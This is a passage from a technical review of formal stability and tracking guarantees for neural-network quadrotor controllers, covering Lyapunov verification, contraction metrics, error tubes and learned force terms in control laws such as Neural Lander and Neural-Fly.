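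The program adds the states that the search finds, called counterexamples, to the training data, adjusts the policy and $V$ to reduce the violation at all of them, and searches again. One term in the training objective pulls chosen states into the sublevel set so that the region grows. Another term keeps the network's weights small, which makes the network easier to bound. The box starts small and grows as training succeeds.

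Gradient ascent takes little compute, but it can miss violations, so an unsuccessful search doesn't prove that there are none. The proof comes from the verifier α,β-CROWN, which checks the whole box by branch-and-bound after training. It repeats the check for different values of $\rho$ to find the largest that passes. Earlier methods ran an exact solver in every round of training to produce the counterexamples, which took far longer.

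Near hover, $V$ barely changes, so even a slightly loose bound makes verification fail. Yang and colleagues therefore bias the verifier toward splitting the box at the hover state.

### A whole square instead of a circle

Earlier methods certified a smaller region of attraction than they could have. They proved that $V$ decreases throughout a box, then took the largest sublevel set of $V$ that fits inside it. The box is not a region of attraction, because a drone near its edge can leave it even while $V$ decreases.

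Yang and colleagues show what this loses with a point that moves in a plane:

$$x_{t+1}=x_t+0.1\,u_t, \qquad u_t=-x_t, \qquad V(x)=x^\top x.$$

The box is the square from −1 to 1 in both directions. Each step multiplies the position by 0.9, so every point in the square moves straight towards the centre, and the whole square is a region of attraction. But the sublevel sets of $V$ are circles, and the largest circle that fits inside the square covers only 79% of it.

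The loss is far greater with more variables. A ball inscribed in a cube fills 8% of it in six dimensions and about 0.03% in 12.

The new method takes $S$ to be the part of the sublevel set that lies inside the box, and lets the sublevel set extend beyond the box. It then checks that every state in the box satisfies

$$\big(V(x^+)\le(1-\kappa)V(x)\ \text{ and }\ x^+\text{ is in the box}\big)\quad\text{or}\quad V(x)\ge\rho.$$

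In the example, any $\rho$ above 2 puts the whole square in $S$, including its corners. Checking that $x^+$ stays in the box replaces the requirement that the sublevel set fit inside the box.

The condition also does not apply to states outside the sublevel set, which allowed training to succeed for the planar quadrotor. When Yang and colleagues instead required $V$ to fall throughout the box, the gradient search always found counterexamples and training never succeeded. Some states in the box may lie outside the true region of attraction, where no Lyapunov function could fall all the way to hover.

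### The first proofs for quadrotors

Hongkai Dai and colleagues say their paper, *Lyapunov-stable neural-network control*, was the first work to train a neural policy and a neural Lyapunov function together and prove that they satisfy the Lyapunov conditions. The method uses a third network to approximate the drone's dynamics. All three networks are piecewise linear, so a mixed-integer solver can find exactly which state violates the conditions most.

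The networks had to be tiny to keep the solver's running time manageable. For the planar quadrotor, the dynamics network had two layers of seven neurons, and the policy had layers of six and four. The proof covered a box extending 0.75 m from the target, with tilts up to 90 degrees and speeds up to 4 m/s along each axis. Training and verification took a day. The certified region is the largest sublevel set of the Lyapunov function that fits inside that box, and Dai and colleagues concede that it can be small.

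The proof applies to the dynamics network, not to the equations of motion. The 10,000 simulations that compared this policy with the LQR used the actual equations and started from a slightly larger box. The policy returned the drone to hover 9,996 times and the LQR 8,078 times. These results are evidence that the policy also works under the actual equations, but they don't prove it.

Three years later, Yang and colleagues verified a planar quadrotor using its equations directly, including the sine and cosine of the tilt. The policy had two layers of eight neurons, and the box was almost the same as before. Verification took 1.1 hours.

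They also proved a result for a drone that cannot measure its full state. A simulated lidar sensor measures the distance to the ground along six rays, up to 5 m, and a second network, called an observer, estimates the state from those readings. The policy takes both the estimate and the readings as input. The proof has to cover every combination of true state and estimation error, so the errors become extra state variables. Verification took 8.9 hours.

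This drone must stay 1 m above the ground. The proof involves four physical variables (height, tilt and their rates of change) and the four corresponding errors. It leaves out horizontal position and speed, so the drone can satisfy the property while drifting sideways. The training box is small, with the true height within 0.1 m of the target and the estimated height within 0.05 m of the true one. The sensor has no noise, and the only uncertainty is in the initial state and its estimate.

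Yang and colleagues also found a mistake in the code of DITL, a 2023 tool that had appeared to verify a planar aircraft with six state variables. The conditions are hard to check near the target, so the code should have skipped a cube there, where all six variables are below 0.1 in absolute value. Instead, it skipped every state where any one of them is. Since each variable ranges from −1 to 1, this left 47% of the region unchecked rather than one part in a million. The corrected version could not complete training on that aircraft.

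### Much larger regions, mostly without proof

The size of the training box limits the region that these methods can find. Li and colleagues remove this limit with the help of a theorem by the mathematician Vladimir Zubov, which describes the true region of attraction exactly. Let $\phi(t,x)$ be the drone's state at time $t$ after starting from $x$, with hover at zero, and define

$$W(x)=\tanh\!\Big(a\int_0^\infty \lVert\phi(t,x)\rVert^p\,dt\Big),$$

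where $a$ and $p$ are positive constants. The integral adds up the drone's distance from hover over the entire flight. If the drone converges quickly enough, the integral is finite and $W$ is below 1. If the drone never settles, the integral is infinite and $W$ equals 1. The region of attraction is therefore the set of states where $W$ is below 1.

A network that approximates $W$ can serve as the Lyapunov function, and during training it shows the current edge of the region. The program selects some training states inside the region and others near or beyond the edge. Random sampling would rarely produce this mixture because the region can be so small. For a pole balanced on a cart, which has four state variables, the final region fills less than 1% of the training box. The program also simulates flights from inside the region and enlarges the box to contain every flight that converges.

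For the planar quadrotor, the box grew from 0.3 m to 12 m in each horizontal direction and came to include speeds of about 20 m/s and tilts of almost two full turns. The resulting region had, on average, 150,000 times the volume of the best earlier method's. With six state variables, that makes it about seven times as wide in each direction.

Although Li and colleagues removed counterexamples after the first stage of training until a strong gradient search found no more, they could not formally verify the whole of this large region. They proved only that a smaller set, where $V\le 0.2$, is forward invariant.

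The proof needs to cover only the thin band where $V$ lies between 0.2 and 0.20001. If $V$ falls everywhere in this band and the drone cannot leave through the sides of the box, a drone inside the set can never get out. The proof doesn't show that the drone reaches hover, because it doesn't cover the region deeper inside, where the drone might circle forever.

| System | State variables | What the verifier proved | Time |
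|---|---|---|---|
| Six small test problems | 2 | Convergence to a tiny set around the target | 3 to 4 seconds |
| Pole on a cart | 4 | Convergence to a tiny set around the target | 21 hours |
| Planar quadrotor | 6 | Forward invariance of one set | 58 hours |
| Full quadrotor | 12 | Nothing | |

Part of the difficulty comes from working in continuous time. The condition $\nabla V\cdot f<0$ multiplies the derivatives of one network by rates of change that depend on another, and linear bounds on products are loose. Yang and colleagues avoided these derivatives in their 1.1-hour proof by using discrete time. They also used a quadratic $V$ and a much smaller box, so their success and the 58-hour partial result are for different tasks.

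### A violation need not be a crash

Li and colleagues' 12-state quadrotor controller completed a million simulated flights without a failure, all starting inside the region they had found. But even after prolonged retraining, longer gradient searches often still found states where $V$ does not fall.

These results are compatible because a violation shows only that this particular $V$ cannot be used to prove convergence, and the drone may still converge. For the level drone, a natural first guess at a Lyapunov function is $4p^2+v^2$, which resembles the energy of a weight on a spring. If the drone starts at rest 0.1 m above its target, this function rises from 0.04 to 0.040016 in one step, so it doesn't work. The drone does return to its target from every state, which can be proved with $3p^2+(p+v)^2$ instead.

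If a drone starts inside a bounded sublevel set and fails to converge, $V$ must stop falling somewhere along its path. Every such failure therefore produces a violation, but many violations come from an imperfect $V$ instead. Searching for violations is therefore a stricter test than simulating flights. For the planar quadrotor, after only the first stage of training, all sampled flights converged in every training run, but no run passed the search for violations. Completing the second stage removed the violations that the search could find.

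For the 12-state drone, nobody can yet tell which kind of violation remains. The million flights do not rule out a small set of starting states from which the drone crashes, and because of the violations, neither does $V$.

### Had anyone certified a 12-state quadrotor before?

Li and colleagues write that no previous method had estimated the region of attraction for this 12-state system. Their comparison does not include the paper by Dai and colleagues, who had worked on a 12-state quadrotor four years earlier.

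Their solver found a policy and a Lyapunov function that passed its checks, up to a small numerical tolerance. Adding counterexamples to the training data did not work within five days. A second procedure, which directly reduces the worst violation the solver finds, succeeded in 66 hours on average. If $V$ is positive on the edge of the verified box and decreases over time inside it, some sublevel set around hover must fit in the box. This implies a region of attraction for the model in the proof, but the paper does not give its size and describes the verified boxes in its timing tests as relatively small.

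That model was again a network, with a mean squared error of about $10^{-4}$, compared with $10^{-6}$ for the planar quadrotor's model. A more accurate network would have been too large for the solver. When Dai and colleagues simulated the policy with the real equations of motion, the drone still reached hover, but $V$ sometimes rose during the flight, so the certificate is valid only for the network model.

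The later claim holds if it refers only to a region for the quadrotor's actual equations, but if it covers all earlier work on 12-state drones, it overlooks a proof for an approximate model. Neither paper proves convergence for the actual equations.

Formal results with more than six state variables establish different things. Only four of the eight variables in the lidar proof describe the drone. *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis* uses contraction to verify a region for its ten-state drone model, but that region is not forward invariant. The reachability proofs for the 12-state quadrotor benchmark cover only altitude, not a return to hover.

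### Stability in the verification competition

In the 2026 verification competition, only two tools completely solved LSNC-ReLU, a quadrotor stability benchmark proposed by the α,β-CROWN team. In each of its 80 instances, the tool must either prove the Lyapunov condition on a ring of states, $c_1<V(x)<c_2$, around the planar quadrotor's hover state or find a counterexample. Proving the condition on one ring does not establish stability, since the drone has to cross every value of $V$ on its way to hover.

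In 2025, α,β-CROWN was the only tool with any results on this benchmark, proving 68 instances and refuting 12. In 2026, α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck both achieved those same results. Ladner and colleagues list two other tools that found some of the counterexamples but proved none of the rings.

Two separately written tools agree on the 68 proofs, which makes a bug a less likely explanation for them. The proofs still apply only to a simplified drone, in which a small ReLU network replaces the equations of motion, as in the work of Dai and colleagues, so that tools that don't support sines and cosines can be included. A proof for the original equations would need a bound on this network's error, which Ladner and colleagues do not report.

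### A drone that never hovers

A racing drone doesn't stop between gates, so it has no equilibrium $x^*$ at which to impose the condition $V(x^*)=0$. A racing policy doesn't return to hover, and more computing power would not make it possible to prove that it does.

A hover controller could still take over as an emergency stop if the racing policy fails, but its guarantee would apply only if the drone were inside the certified region when it took over. The region that Yang and colleagues certified contains no speed above 4 m/s along either axis, while MonoRace reaches 28 m/s.

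Enlarging the region takes more than better verification, because a fast drone needs room to brake. The planar quadrotor in the examples has a maximum thrust of about 2.7 times its weight. Without drag, it needs almost 16 m to stop from 28 m/s while holding its height. A forward invariant set contains the whole path of every flight that starts in it, so any certified region that includes this speed must extend at least that far in the direction of flight. On a race track, that space may contain gates, and the Lyapunov conditions do not rule out a collision with them.

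The hover target can also move along the track, with the drone following it. This preserves the guarantee if the target moves slowly enough for the drone to stay inside the region around it. For the level drone with $V<0.27$, the target can safely move about 2 cm at each control step, or 0.2 m/s. The limit is so low partly because $V$ includes the drone's velocity as an error, even when the drone is moving in the right direction. A guarantee at racing speed requires comparing the drone with a planned trajectory that specifies velocity as well as position.

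## Bounding the tracking error on fast trajectories with contraction

A racing drone follows a planned trajectory along the track. At each instant $t$, the plan gives a reference state $x'(t)$, which is the position, velocity and tilt the drone should have, and the commands $u'(t)$ that would produce this motion in a perfect model. A race team needs a limit on the distance between the drone's actual state $x(t)$ and $x'(t)$. For a path through the centre of a 1.5 m gate, that limit must be below 0.75 m minus half the drone's width.

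Contraction means that any two trajectories of the closed-loop system approach each other at a known rate. The reference trajectory is itself a possible trajectory of that system, so the drone approaches it. One proof therefore covers every reference trajectory that stays well inside the region where contraction holds. A Lyapunov function can also bound the tracking error for one reference trajectory, but each new one would need a new proof.

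### Measuring the distance between two flights

A tiny displacement $\delta$ between two flights changes at the rate $\dot\delta=J(x)\,\delta$, where the Jacobian $J$ contains the derivatives of the closed loop's equations of motion. The ordinary length of $\delta$ can grow for a while even if the flights eventually meet, so it is a poor measure of whether they converge. For example, two drones at the same height with different climb rates first move apart.

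Contraction theory instead measures length with a metric $M(x)$, a symmetric matrix that gives different weights to errors in different state variables. The weights may vary from state to state:

$$\text{length}^2=\delta^\top M(x)\,\delta, \qquad aI\preceq M(x)\preceq bI.$$

The sign $\preceq$ means that the right-hand side minus the left has no negative eigenvalues. The positive constants $a$ and $b$ keep the new length between $\sqrt a$ and $\sqrt b$ times the ordinary one. The closed loop is contracting at rate $c$ if every state in the region satisfies

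$$MJ+J^\top M+\dot M+2cM\preceq 0,$$

where $\dot M$ is the rate at which the metric changes along the flight. The first three terms give the rate of change of the squared length. The inequality makes the squared length shrink at least as fast as $e^{-2ct}$, and the length itself at least as fast as $e^{-ct}$. If the controller is not yet fixed, a metric for which some controller achieves this is a control contraction metric.

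For flights that are further apart, the distance $d$ is the length of the shortest path between their states, measured with $M$. Every small piece of the path shrinks at rate $c$, so $d$ does too. Converting back to ordinary distance gives the first bound:

$$\lVert x(t)-x'(t)\rVert\le\sqrt{\frac ba}\;e^{-ct}\,\lVert x(0)-x'(0)\rVert.$$

A disturbance such as wind acts on the drone and not on the plan, so it moves only one end of the path. If its size is at most $w$, it lengthens the path by at most $\sqrt b\,w$ per second, while contraction shortens it by at least $c\,d$:

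$$\dot d\le -c\,d+\sqrt b\,w.$$

Once the initial error has died away, $d$ is at most $\sqrt b\,w/c$. Dividing by $\sqrt a$ gives the second bound:

$$\lVert x(t)-x'(t)\rVert\le\sqrt{\frac ba}\cdot\frac wc.$$

Sun, Jha and Fan (2020) prove both bounds for learned controllers in *Learning Certified Control Using Contraction Metric*. The argument requires the whole path connecting the two flights to stay in the region where the inequality holds. Preciado (2026) points out in *Neurosymbolic Synthesis of Contraction Metrics with Certified Verification* that it is not enough for the two flights themselves to stay there.

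### Error tubes

The states within the guaranteed distance of the reference form an error tube. A planner can then choose a path whose whole tube misses the obstacles, an approach that Tsukamoto, Chung and Slotine review in *Contraction Theory for Nonlinear Stability Analysis and Learning-based Control* (2021). The tube has to be narrow to be useful. *Safe Feedback Motion Planning* (2020) shows a robot whose tube is too wide to pass between two obstacles.

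A tube can be much wider than the errors that actually occur. Suppose the level drone from the earlier examples reacts continuously, with vertical acceleration $-4p-4v$. Its Lyapunov function, $3p^2+(p+v)^2$, also works as a metric if $p$ and $v$ stand for the differences between two flights:

$$M=\begin{pmatrix}4&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

This metric satisfies the inequality with $c=0.84$ per second, and its eigenvalues give $a=0.70$ and $b=4.30$. For a vertical gust of at most 0.1 m/s², the second bound is 0.30 m, but no such gust, however it varies, can push this drone more than 0.025 m from its planned height.

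Much of the gap comes from using only $a$ and $b$. Using $b$ allows for wind that pushes in the direction the metric weights most, and using $a$ allows for an error in the direction it weights least. But the wind acts only on the velocity, which has a weight of 1, and only the height error matters for a collision. Since $3p^2$ never exceeds the squared distance, the height error is at most $0.1/(0.84\sqrt3)$, or 0.07 m, which makes the tube less than a quarter as wide with the same metric.

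### Metrics checked at samples

Nobody can write down a good metric for a full quadrotor by inspection, so researchers train one. Sun, Jha and Fan train a metric and a controller together on 130,000 random combinations of actual state, reference state and reference command. The training program evaluates the matrix inequality at each sample and penalizes any violation. It doesn't have to simulate flights, because the inequality concerns a single instant.

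After training on the inequality alone, only about 1% of samples satisfied it. The program therefore adds two conditions from the theory of control contraction metrics. These conditions involve only the metric and guarantee that a suitable controller exists. With them in the training objective, nearly all samples satisfied the inequality.

In simulation on a quadrotor with nine state variables, the resulting learned controller had the lowest total relative tracking error, at 0.77, compared with 0.98 for model predictive control, 1.10 for an older contraction method based on polynomial optimization, and 1.42 for reinforcement learning. The older contraction method took 12.6 ms to compute each command, while the learned controller took 0.4 ms.

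None of this proves that the inequality holds at states between the samples. One way to cover those states is to evaluate the inequality on a grid and bound how fast its largest eigenvalue can change. Suppose that eigenvalue changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance and every state is within $\tau$ of a grid point. The inequality then holds everywhere if the eigenvalue is below $-L\tau$ at every grid point.

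Sun, Jha and Fan did this check for a car with four state variables, a simplified controller and tracking errors of at most 0.1 in each variable. They obtained $L=616.8$, calculated in part from the steepest slope found at 10,000 random points. The slope could be steeper between those points, so even this check is not a proof.

The grid becomes impossible for a drone with ten state variables. For $n$ variables that each range from $-B$ to $B$, and an inequality that holds with a margin $s$, Preciado shows that a grid is fine enough if it has

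$$N\ge 1+\frac{B\sqrt n\,L}{s}$$

points along each axis, or $N^n$ in total. With $B=1$, $s=1$ and the car's value of $L$, ten variables require about 1,950 points per axis and $10^{33}$ altogether. The controller of Sun, Jha and Fan would need an even larger grid, because their inequality has to hold for every combination of actual state, reference state and reference command. For their quadrotor, that makes 21 numbers.

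In *Neural Contraction Metrics with Formal Guarantees for Discrete-Time Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025) train a metric and then verify it with the neural-network verifier α,β-CROWN instead of a grid. Their condition compares distances before and after a time step, so the dynamics need only be continuous.

### Training that ends in a proof

*Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis*, by Akash Harapanahalli, Samuel Coogan and Alexander Davydov, puts the verifier inside the training loop. The method trains two networks together, each with two hidden layers of 32 neurons. One is the policy $\pi(x)$. The other outputs a triangular matrix $\Theta(x)$, which gives the metric

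$$M(x)=\Theta(x)^\top\Theta(x)+aI.$$

This formula guarantees the lower bound $a$ whatever the network's parameters are.

At each training step, the program computes bounds on the contraction inequality over a whole box of states. The dependency problem makes these bounds loose if the program uses the usual symmetric form. Harapanahalli and colleagues therefore bound a different matrix, which is not symmetric:

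$$G=a(J+cI)+\Theta^\top\big[\dot\Theta+\Theta(J+cI)\big].$$

Adding $G$ to its transpose gives the left-hand side of the contraction inequality, so the two conditions are equivalent at any single state. But over a box of states, $G$ can give much tighter bounds, because it combines $\dot\Theta$ with $\Theta(J+cI)$ before multiplying by $\Theta^\top$.

The paper demonstrates this with a single state variable, $a=0$ and $c=0.5$. In the example, $\Theta$ lies between 0.5 and 1, $\dot\Theta$ between −2 and −1.5, and $J$ between −1 and 1. Interval arithmetic on the symmetric form gives a range of −5.75 to 1.5, which doesn't prove contraction because it includes positive values. The same arithmetic on $2G$ gives a range of −5 to 0, which is enough to prove it.

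With ten state variables, $G$ has 100 entries, and bound propagation gives a lower and an upper limit for each. The program must then verify that every matrix within these limits satisfies the condition. It would be enough to check the corner cases, in which each entry is at one of its two limits, but there are $2^{100}$ of them, more than $10^{30}$.

A theorem that Jiří Rohn published in 1994 reduces this number to $2^{10}$, or 1,024. To see why, take any direction $v$ in which the distance between two flights might grow. The quantity to bound is

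$$v^\top G v=\sum_{i,j}G_{ij}\,v_i v_j.$$

The quadratic form $v^\top G v$ is largest when $G_{ij}$ is at its upper limit wherever $v_iv_j$ is positive and at its lower limit wherever $v_iv_j$ is negative. The worst matrix therefore depends only on the signs of the ten components of $v$, and a graphics processor can check all 1,024 combinations of signs in parallel.

This test is exact for the computed limits. An earlier test, in *Verifying Closed-Loop Contractivity of Learning-Based Controllers via Partitioning* (Davydov, 2025), checks a single matrix for each box, in which every off-diagonal entry has its largest possible absolute value. This ignores the entries' signs, which makes the test too strict. For example, an $n \times n$ matrix whose entries all equal −1 satisfies the condition, but changing its off-diagonal entries to 1 gives an eigenvalue of $n-2$. This is zero for the inverted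 pendulum that Davydov certified, which has two state variables, but 8 for a system with ten.

The training loss is zero only if the box passes the test and the metric stays below $b$, so a zero loss completes the proof for that box. The program starts with a small region and enlarges it each time the loss reaches zero, until it covers the full target. It divides the region into 100 pieces by roll and pitch. Training took 10,479 steps and 644 seconds on a desktop with an ordinary graphics card.

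### From one policy to every plan

The policy has to follow any plan, including plans that did not exist during training. It does so with the control law

$$u=\pi(x)-\pi(x')+u'.$$

When the drone is exactly on the reference trajectory, the first two terms cancel and the command is $u'$. The reference is therefore a trajectory of the closed-loop system, as the contraction argument requires.

The terms $-\pi(x')+u'$ depend on the plan but not on the drone's actual state. They don't change the Jacobian $J$, because in this model the commands enter the equations with constant coefficients. They could still affect $\dot M$ by changing how the state evolves, since the metric can vary with the state. Using a metric that depends only on position and velocity prevents this, because the commands directly change only the thrust and the three attitude angles.

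The control law needs only two evaluations of a small network. Some other contraction controllers must find the shortest path between $x$ and $x'$ before each command. Finding it took 20 to 30 ms even for a planar aircraft in *Tube-Certified Trajectory Tracking for Nonlinear Systems With Robust Control Contraction Metrics* (Zhao, Lakshmanan and colleagues, 2021), whereas MonoRace's policy issues a command every 2 ms.

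### The certified region and a race

The certified region extends 10 m from the centre in each direction. It allows speeds of up to 5 m/s along each axis, roll and pitch of up to 22.5 degrees, and thrust between two thirds and four thirds of the drone's weight. The heading can vary by 90 degrees to either side.

MonoRace's top speed is more than five times the speed limit along one axis. A drone that holds its height while tilted 22.5 degrees about one axis accelerates sideways at only 0.41 times gravity, whereas a racing drone reaches several times gravity. The heading limit would also be a problem, because a drone that faces forwards usually turns through a full circle on every lap.

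The model omits drag and wind. It also assumes that an inner controller changes the thrust and attitude angles at exactly the rates the policy requests, with no upper limit on those rates. Real motors limit these rates, and Harapanahalli and colleagues leave bounded commands to future work.

They also leave forward invariance to future work. Without it, the tracking theorem applies only if a whole tube around the reference fits inside the region. A plan that tilts the drone to the full 22.5 degrees fails this condition because it leaves no room for error. Racing plans use as much tilt and thrust as they can, so this condition would slow them down even if the region were larger.

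### Seven metres of error

The paper's constants are $a=1$, $b=50$ and $c=0.1$ per second. Harapanahalli and colleagues do not calculate what these constants imply for tracking, so the figures below come from substituting them into the two bounds.

At this rate, the error bound takes $\ln 2/0.1$, or about 7 seconds, to halve. Because the factor $\sqrt{b/a}$ is about 7, the bound for a drone that starts 0.1 m off its path starts at 0.7 m. It takes almost 20 seconds to fall to 0.1 m, which is longer than MonoRace took to finish both laps (less than 17 seconds).

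For a steady disturbance of 0.1 m/s², the second bound is

$$\sqrt{50}\cdot\frac{0.1}{0.1}\approx 7.1.$$

The error combines all ten state variables, so the drone could be up to 7 m from its planned position, almost five times the width of a gate. A disturbance of 0.1 m/s² is also small for a race. If drag grows in proportion to speed, a drone that decelerates at 0.35 m/s² when flying at 1 m/s decelerates at nearly 10 m/s² at 28 m/s. At that speed, a 1% error in the estimated drag would be a disturbance of about 0.1 m/s².

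Even the 7 m figure requires a tube that fits inside the certified region, which these constants cannot establish. If the reference hovers at the centre of the region, the tightest limit is the tilt of 0.39 radians. With only $a$, $b$ and $c$ to go on, the tube is sure to fit if the disturbance is at most

$$\frac{0.39\times 0.1}{\sqrt{50}}\approx 0.0055\ \text{m/s}^2.$$

This is close to the 0.003 m/s² that Wei and colleagues' proof allows for the planar quadrotor.

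These are worst-case figures, and the simulated drone tracked its plans far better. Harapanahalli and colleagues started 100 flights from random states in the region, each tracking a path shaped like a trefoil knot. The drones settled onto the path, including those that left the region on the way. The simulation had no wind, so these flights are evidence of how quickly initial errors disappear but do not test the bound for disturbances.

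The bound is so much larger because it combines several pessimistic assumptions. It applies the slowest certified rate to the whole region and assumes the wind always pushes in the most harmful direction. It also relies on $a$ and $b$ alone, which made the tube for the level drone more than four times as wide as necessary. The constants may be pessimistic too, since the trained network may not reach the metric's ceiling of 50 and the true rate may be faster than 0.1.

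### What would narrow the tube

With the same $a$ and $b$, keeping the error below 0.5 m under a disturbance of 0.1 m/s² would require a contraction rate of 1.4 per second, 14 times the certified rate. Some of this increase may already be available, because Preciado shows that spare margin in the inequality implies a faster rate. If the left-hand side is below $-\eta I$ everywhere, the rate is at least $c+\eta/(2b)$. With $b=50$, doubling the rate from 0.1 to 0.2 per second requires $\eta=10$.

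Certifying a faster contraction rate is of little use without a limit on the commands. A faster rate usually requires stronger commands, and the theorem does not limit them, so training could produce a policy whose certified rate depends on changes in thrust that no motor can deliver.

Zhao and colleagues take a more direct approach, choosing the metric and controller to minimize the ratio of selected errors, such as position error, to the disturbance. Such a metric is called a robust control contraction metric. They use nearly the same drone model as Harapanahalli and colleagues but allow roll and pitch of up to 60 degrees and thrust between half and twice the drone's weight.

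For wind that accelerates the drone by up to 1 m/s², their position tube has a radius of 0.32 m. The best controller from an older method, which ignores the wind when choosing the metric, gives a radius of 0.58 m. In a simulated field of obstacles, the narrower tube allowed a more direct route that took 9.7 seconds instead of 13.9. If the planned path ran through the middle of a 1.5 m gate, the narrower tube would leave 0.43 m on each side for the drone's half-width, and the wider one would leave 0.17 m.

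The 0.32 m radius is not especially pessimistic either. When Zhao and colleagues made the simulated wind six times as strong as the design value, the tracking error exceeded this radius. However, they solved the matrix inequalities only at grid points, because the exact polynomial method was slow and gave poor results for the quadrotor. The inequalities could therefore fail between the grid points.

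In *Neural Robust Control on Lie Groups Using Contraction Methods*, Lo, Qian and Liu (2026) train a robust metric and a neural controller together. They describe the drone's attitude with a rotation matrix because roll, pitch and yaw angles break down at a pitch of 90 degrees, which a racing drone may reach. They again check only samples.

| Method | Where the inequality was checked | Roll and pitch | Position error for a disturbance of 1 m/s² |
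|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | Grid points | Up to 60° | 0.32 m |
| Lo and colleagues | 131,072 random samples | Up to 57° | 1.27 m |
| Harapanahalli and colleagues | Whole region | Up to 22.5° | 71 m, from $a$, $b$ and $c$ |

The disturbance in Lo et al. also includes unwanted rotation, unlike the others. Still, the only method that proves its inequality over a whole region has by far the widest tube. Part of the difference comes from the crude formula behind the 71 m figure, and nobody has yet computed a tube using that metric's actual shape.

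Some researchers accept a probabilistic bound on the tracking error instead of a worst-case bound. *Statistical Contraction for Chance-Constrained Trajectory Optimization of Non-Gaussian Stochastic Systems* (2026) uses a learned contraction controller on a Crazyflie, a small research drone. The drone flew a planned path among fixed obstacles 15 times. The contraction metric has bounds of 0.5 and 25, so $b/a$ is again 50. According to the paper, collecting enough real flights to sample the disturbances directly is impractical.

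The tube also narrows if the drone can measure the disturbance. Lo and colleagues estimate the wind force from the drone's acceleration and include it in the plan, so that $w$ covers only the error in the estimate. In their simulation, the drone followed a spiral at about 4.5 m/s with a disturbance of size 1. The robust controller stayed within its bound of 1.27, while a plain contraction controller and a conventional one exceeded it. Adding the estimator gave the smallest error, but the estimator took about seven seconds to identify the steady part of the wind, and MonoRace would complete more than 40% of its two laps in that time.

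## Learned terms inside a control law with a stability proof

The policies in the last three sections output every command, so a proof has to cover the whole network over a region of states. An alternative is to write the control law by hand, prove on paper that it is stable, and use a network for one term, usually an estimate of a force that the equations of motion leave out. The proof then needs only a bound on the estimate's error.

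### The hand-written law

Let $e=p-p_r$ be the difference between the drone's position and its planned position. The law combines this error with its rate of change,

$$s=\dot e+\Lambda e,$$

and requests the rotor force

$$u=m(a_r-\Lambda\dot e)+mg\,\hat z-Ks-\hat f.$$

Here $a_r$ is the planned acceleration, $\hat z$ points upwards, $\Lambda$ and $K$ are positive gains, and $\hat f$ is the network's prediction of the unmodelled force $f$. Inserting $u$ into the equation of motion leaves

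$$m\dot s=-Ks+(f-\hat f).$$

If the prediction error never exceeds $\varepsilon$, then $s$ shrinks to at most $\varepsilon/K$ and the position error to at most $\varepsilon/(K\Lambda)$.

The level drone from the earlier examples obeys this law with $\Lambda=2$ and $K/m=2$. For a gust of 0.1 m/s², the bound is $0.1/(2\times2)$, or 0.025 m, which is the drone's true worst case. The general contraction formula gave a bound of 0.30 m. A network that predicted four fifths of the gust would cut the 0.025 m bound to 0.005 m.

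The derivation assumes that the rotors produce the force $u$ at once and without limit, which no real quadrotor can do.

### Neural Lander

Near the ground, the air that the rotors push down increases their lift, which makes precise landing difficult. *Neural Lander* (Shi, Shi and colleagues, 2018) trained a network to predict this force from the drone's height, velocity, attitude and motor commands. The training data came from one flight of about six minutes by an expert pilot.

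The network takes the motor commands as an input, but the controller needs the network's prediction to choose those commands. The controller therefore gives the network the previous command and uses the resulting prediction to compute the next one. Repeating this settles on a consistent command only if any change in the command changes the prediction by a smaller amount. For example, if a change of 1 in the command changes the prediction by 0.5, the mismatch between the previous and next commands halves at each update, but it doubles if the prediction changes by 2.

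The proof therefore needs a limit on how fast the network's output can change. A function has Lipschitz constant $L$ if $L$ is the smallest number for which

$$\lVert \hat f(x)-\hat f(x')\rVert\le L\,\lVert x-x'\rVert$$

for all pairs of inputs. In a ReLU network, the activation functions never enlarge a difference between two inputs. Each weight matrix $W$ enlarges it by at most its spectral norm $\sigma(W)$, the largest factor by which $W$ can stretch a vector. The product of the spectral norms is therefore an upper limit on $L$. Spectral normalization rescales each of the network's $n$ weight matrices during training,

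$$\bar W=\gamma^{1/n}\,\frac{W}{\sigma(W)},$$

so that the product equals a chosen number $\gamma$. This works for a network of any size and needs no verifier.

With $L$ limited in this way, Shi and colleagues prove that the position error shrinks exponentially to at most

$$\frac{\varepsilon_m}{\Lambda\,(K-L\rho)}, \qquad K>L\rho,$$

where $\varepsilon_m$ is the network's largest prediction error. The number $\rho$ comes from an assumption that the command changes by at most $\rho\lVert s\rVert$ between updates. Strictly, this cannot hold on a curved path, where the command has to keep changing even when $s$ is zero. The argument that Shi and colleagues give for it shows only that the changes settle below a small constant $c$. The proof survives with that weaker assumption, but the bound becomes $(\varepsilon_m+Lc)/(\Lambda K)$.

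A bigger gap is that $\varepsilon_m$ is the worst error over every state and command in the permitted set, but flight data show the error only where the drone has flown. The theorem therefore guarantees that the position error stays within some limit, but does not give that limit in centimetres.

In flight, adding the network to the control law eliminated a 0.13 m height error on landing and reduced sideways drift by up to 90%. When the drone flew an ellipse that passed low over a table and beyond its edge, the height error fell from 0.153 m to 0.027 m. A network trained without spectral normalization could produce unexpected commands that led to a crash.

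### The price of a Lipschitz limit

The lift changes abruptly at the edge of the table, but the prediction of a network with a small Lipschitz constant can only change gradually. If the true force jumped by 2 newtons, any continuous prediction would be wrong by at least 1 newton somewhere near the edge. Lowering $L$ therefore increases the denominator of the bound, which tightens the bound, but it can also increase $\varepsilon_m$.

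Spectral normalization also restricts the network more than the proof requires, because the product of the norms can far exceed the true Lipschitz constant. The earlier example $\mathrm{ReLU}(x+1)-\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ has a Lipschitz constant of 1, but its two weight matrices each have a spectral norm of $\sqrt2$, so the product is 2. Limiting the product to 1 would rule out these weights, even though the function's Lipschitz constant is within that limit.

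### Neural-Fly

Neural Lander's network is fixed after training, so it can't respond to a change in the wind. O'Connell, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Neural-Fly Enables Rapid Learning for Agile Flight in Strong Winds*, split the prediction into two parts:

$$\hat f=\phi(x)\,\hat a.$$

The network $\phi$ describes how aerodynamic forces depend on the drone's motion and is the same in every wind. The weights $\hat a$ describe the current wind, and the controller updates them during flight.

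Training used 12 minutes of flight, two minutes in each of six steady winds up to 6.1 m/s. A drone leans into the wind, so a network can infer the wind from the drone's attitude and memorise the corresponding force. To prevent this, a second network predicts the wind from the output of $\phi$, and the training penalises $\phi$ when the prediction is correct.

In flight, the weights follow

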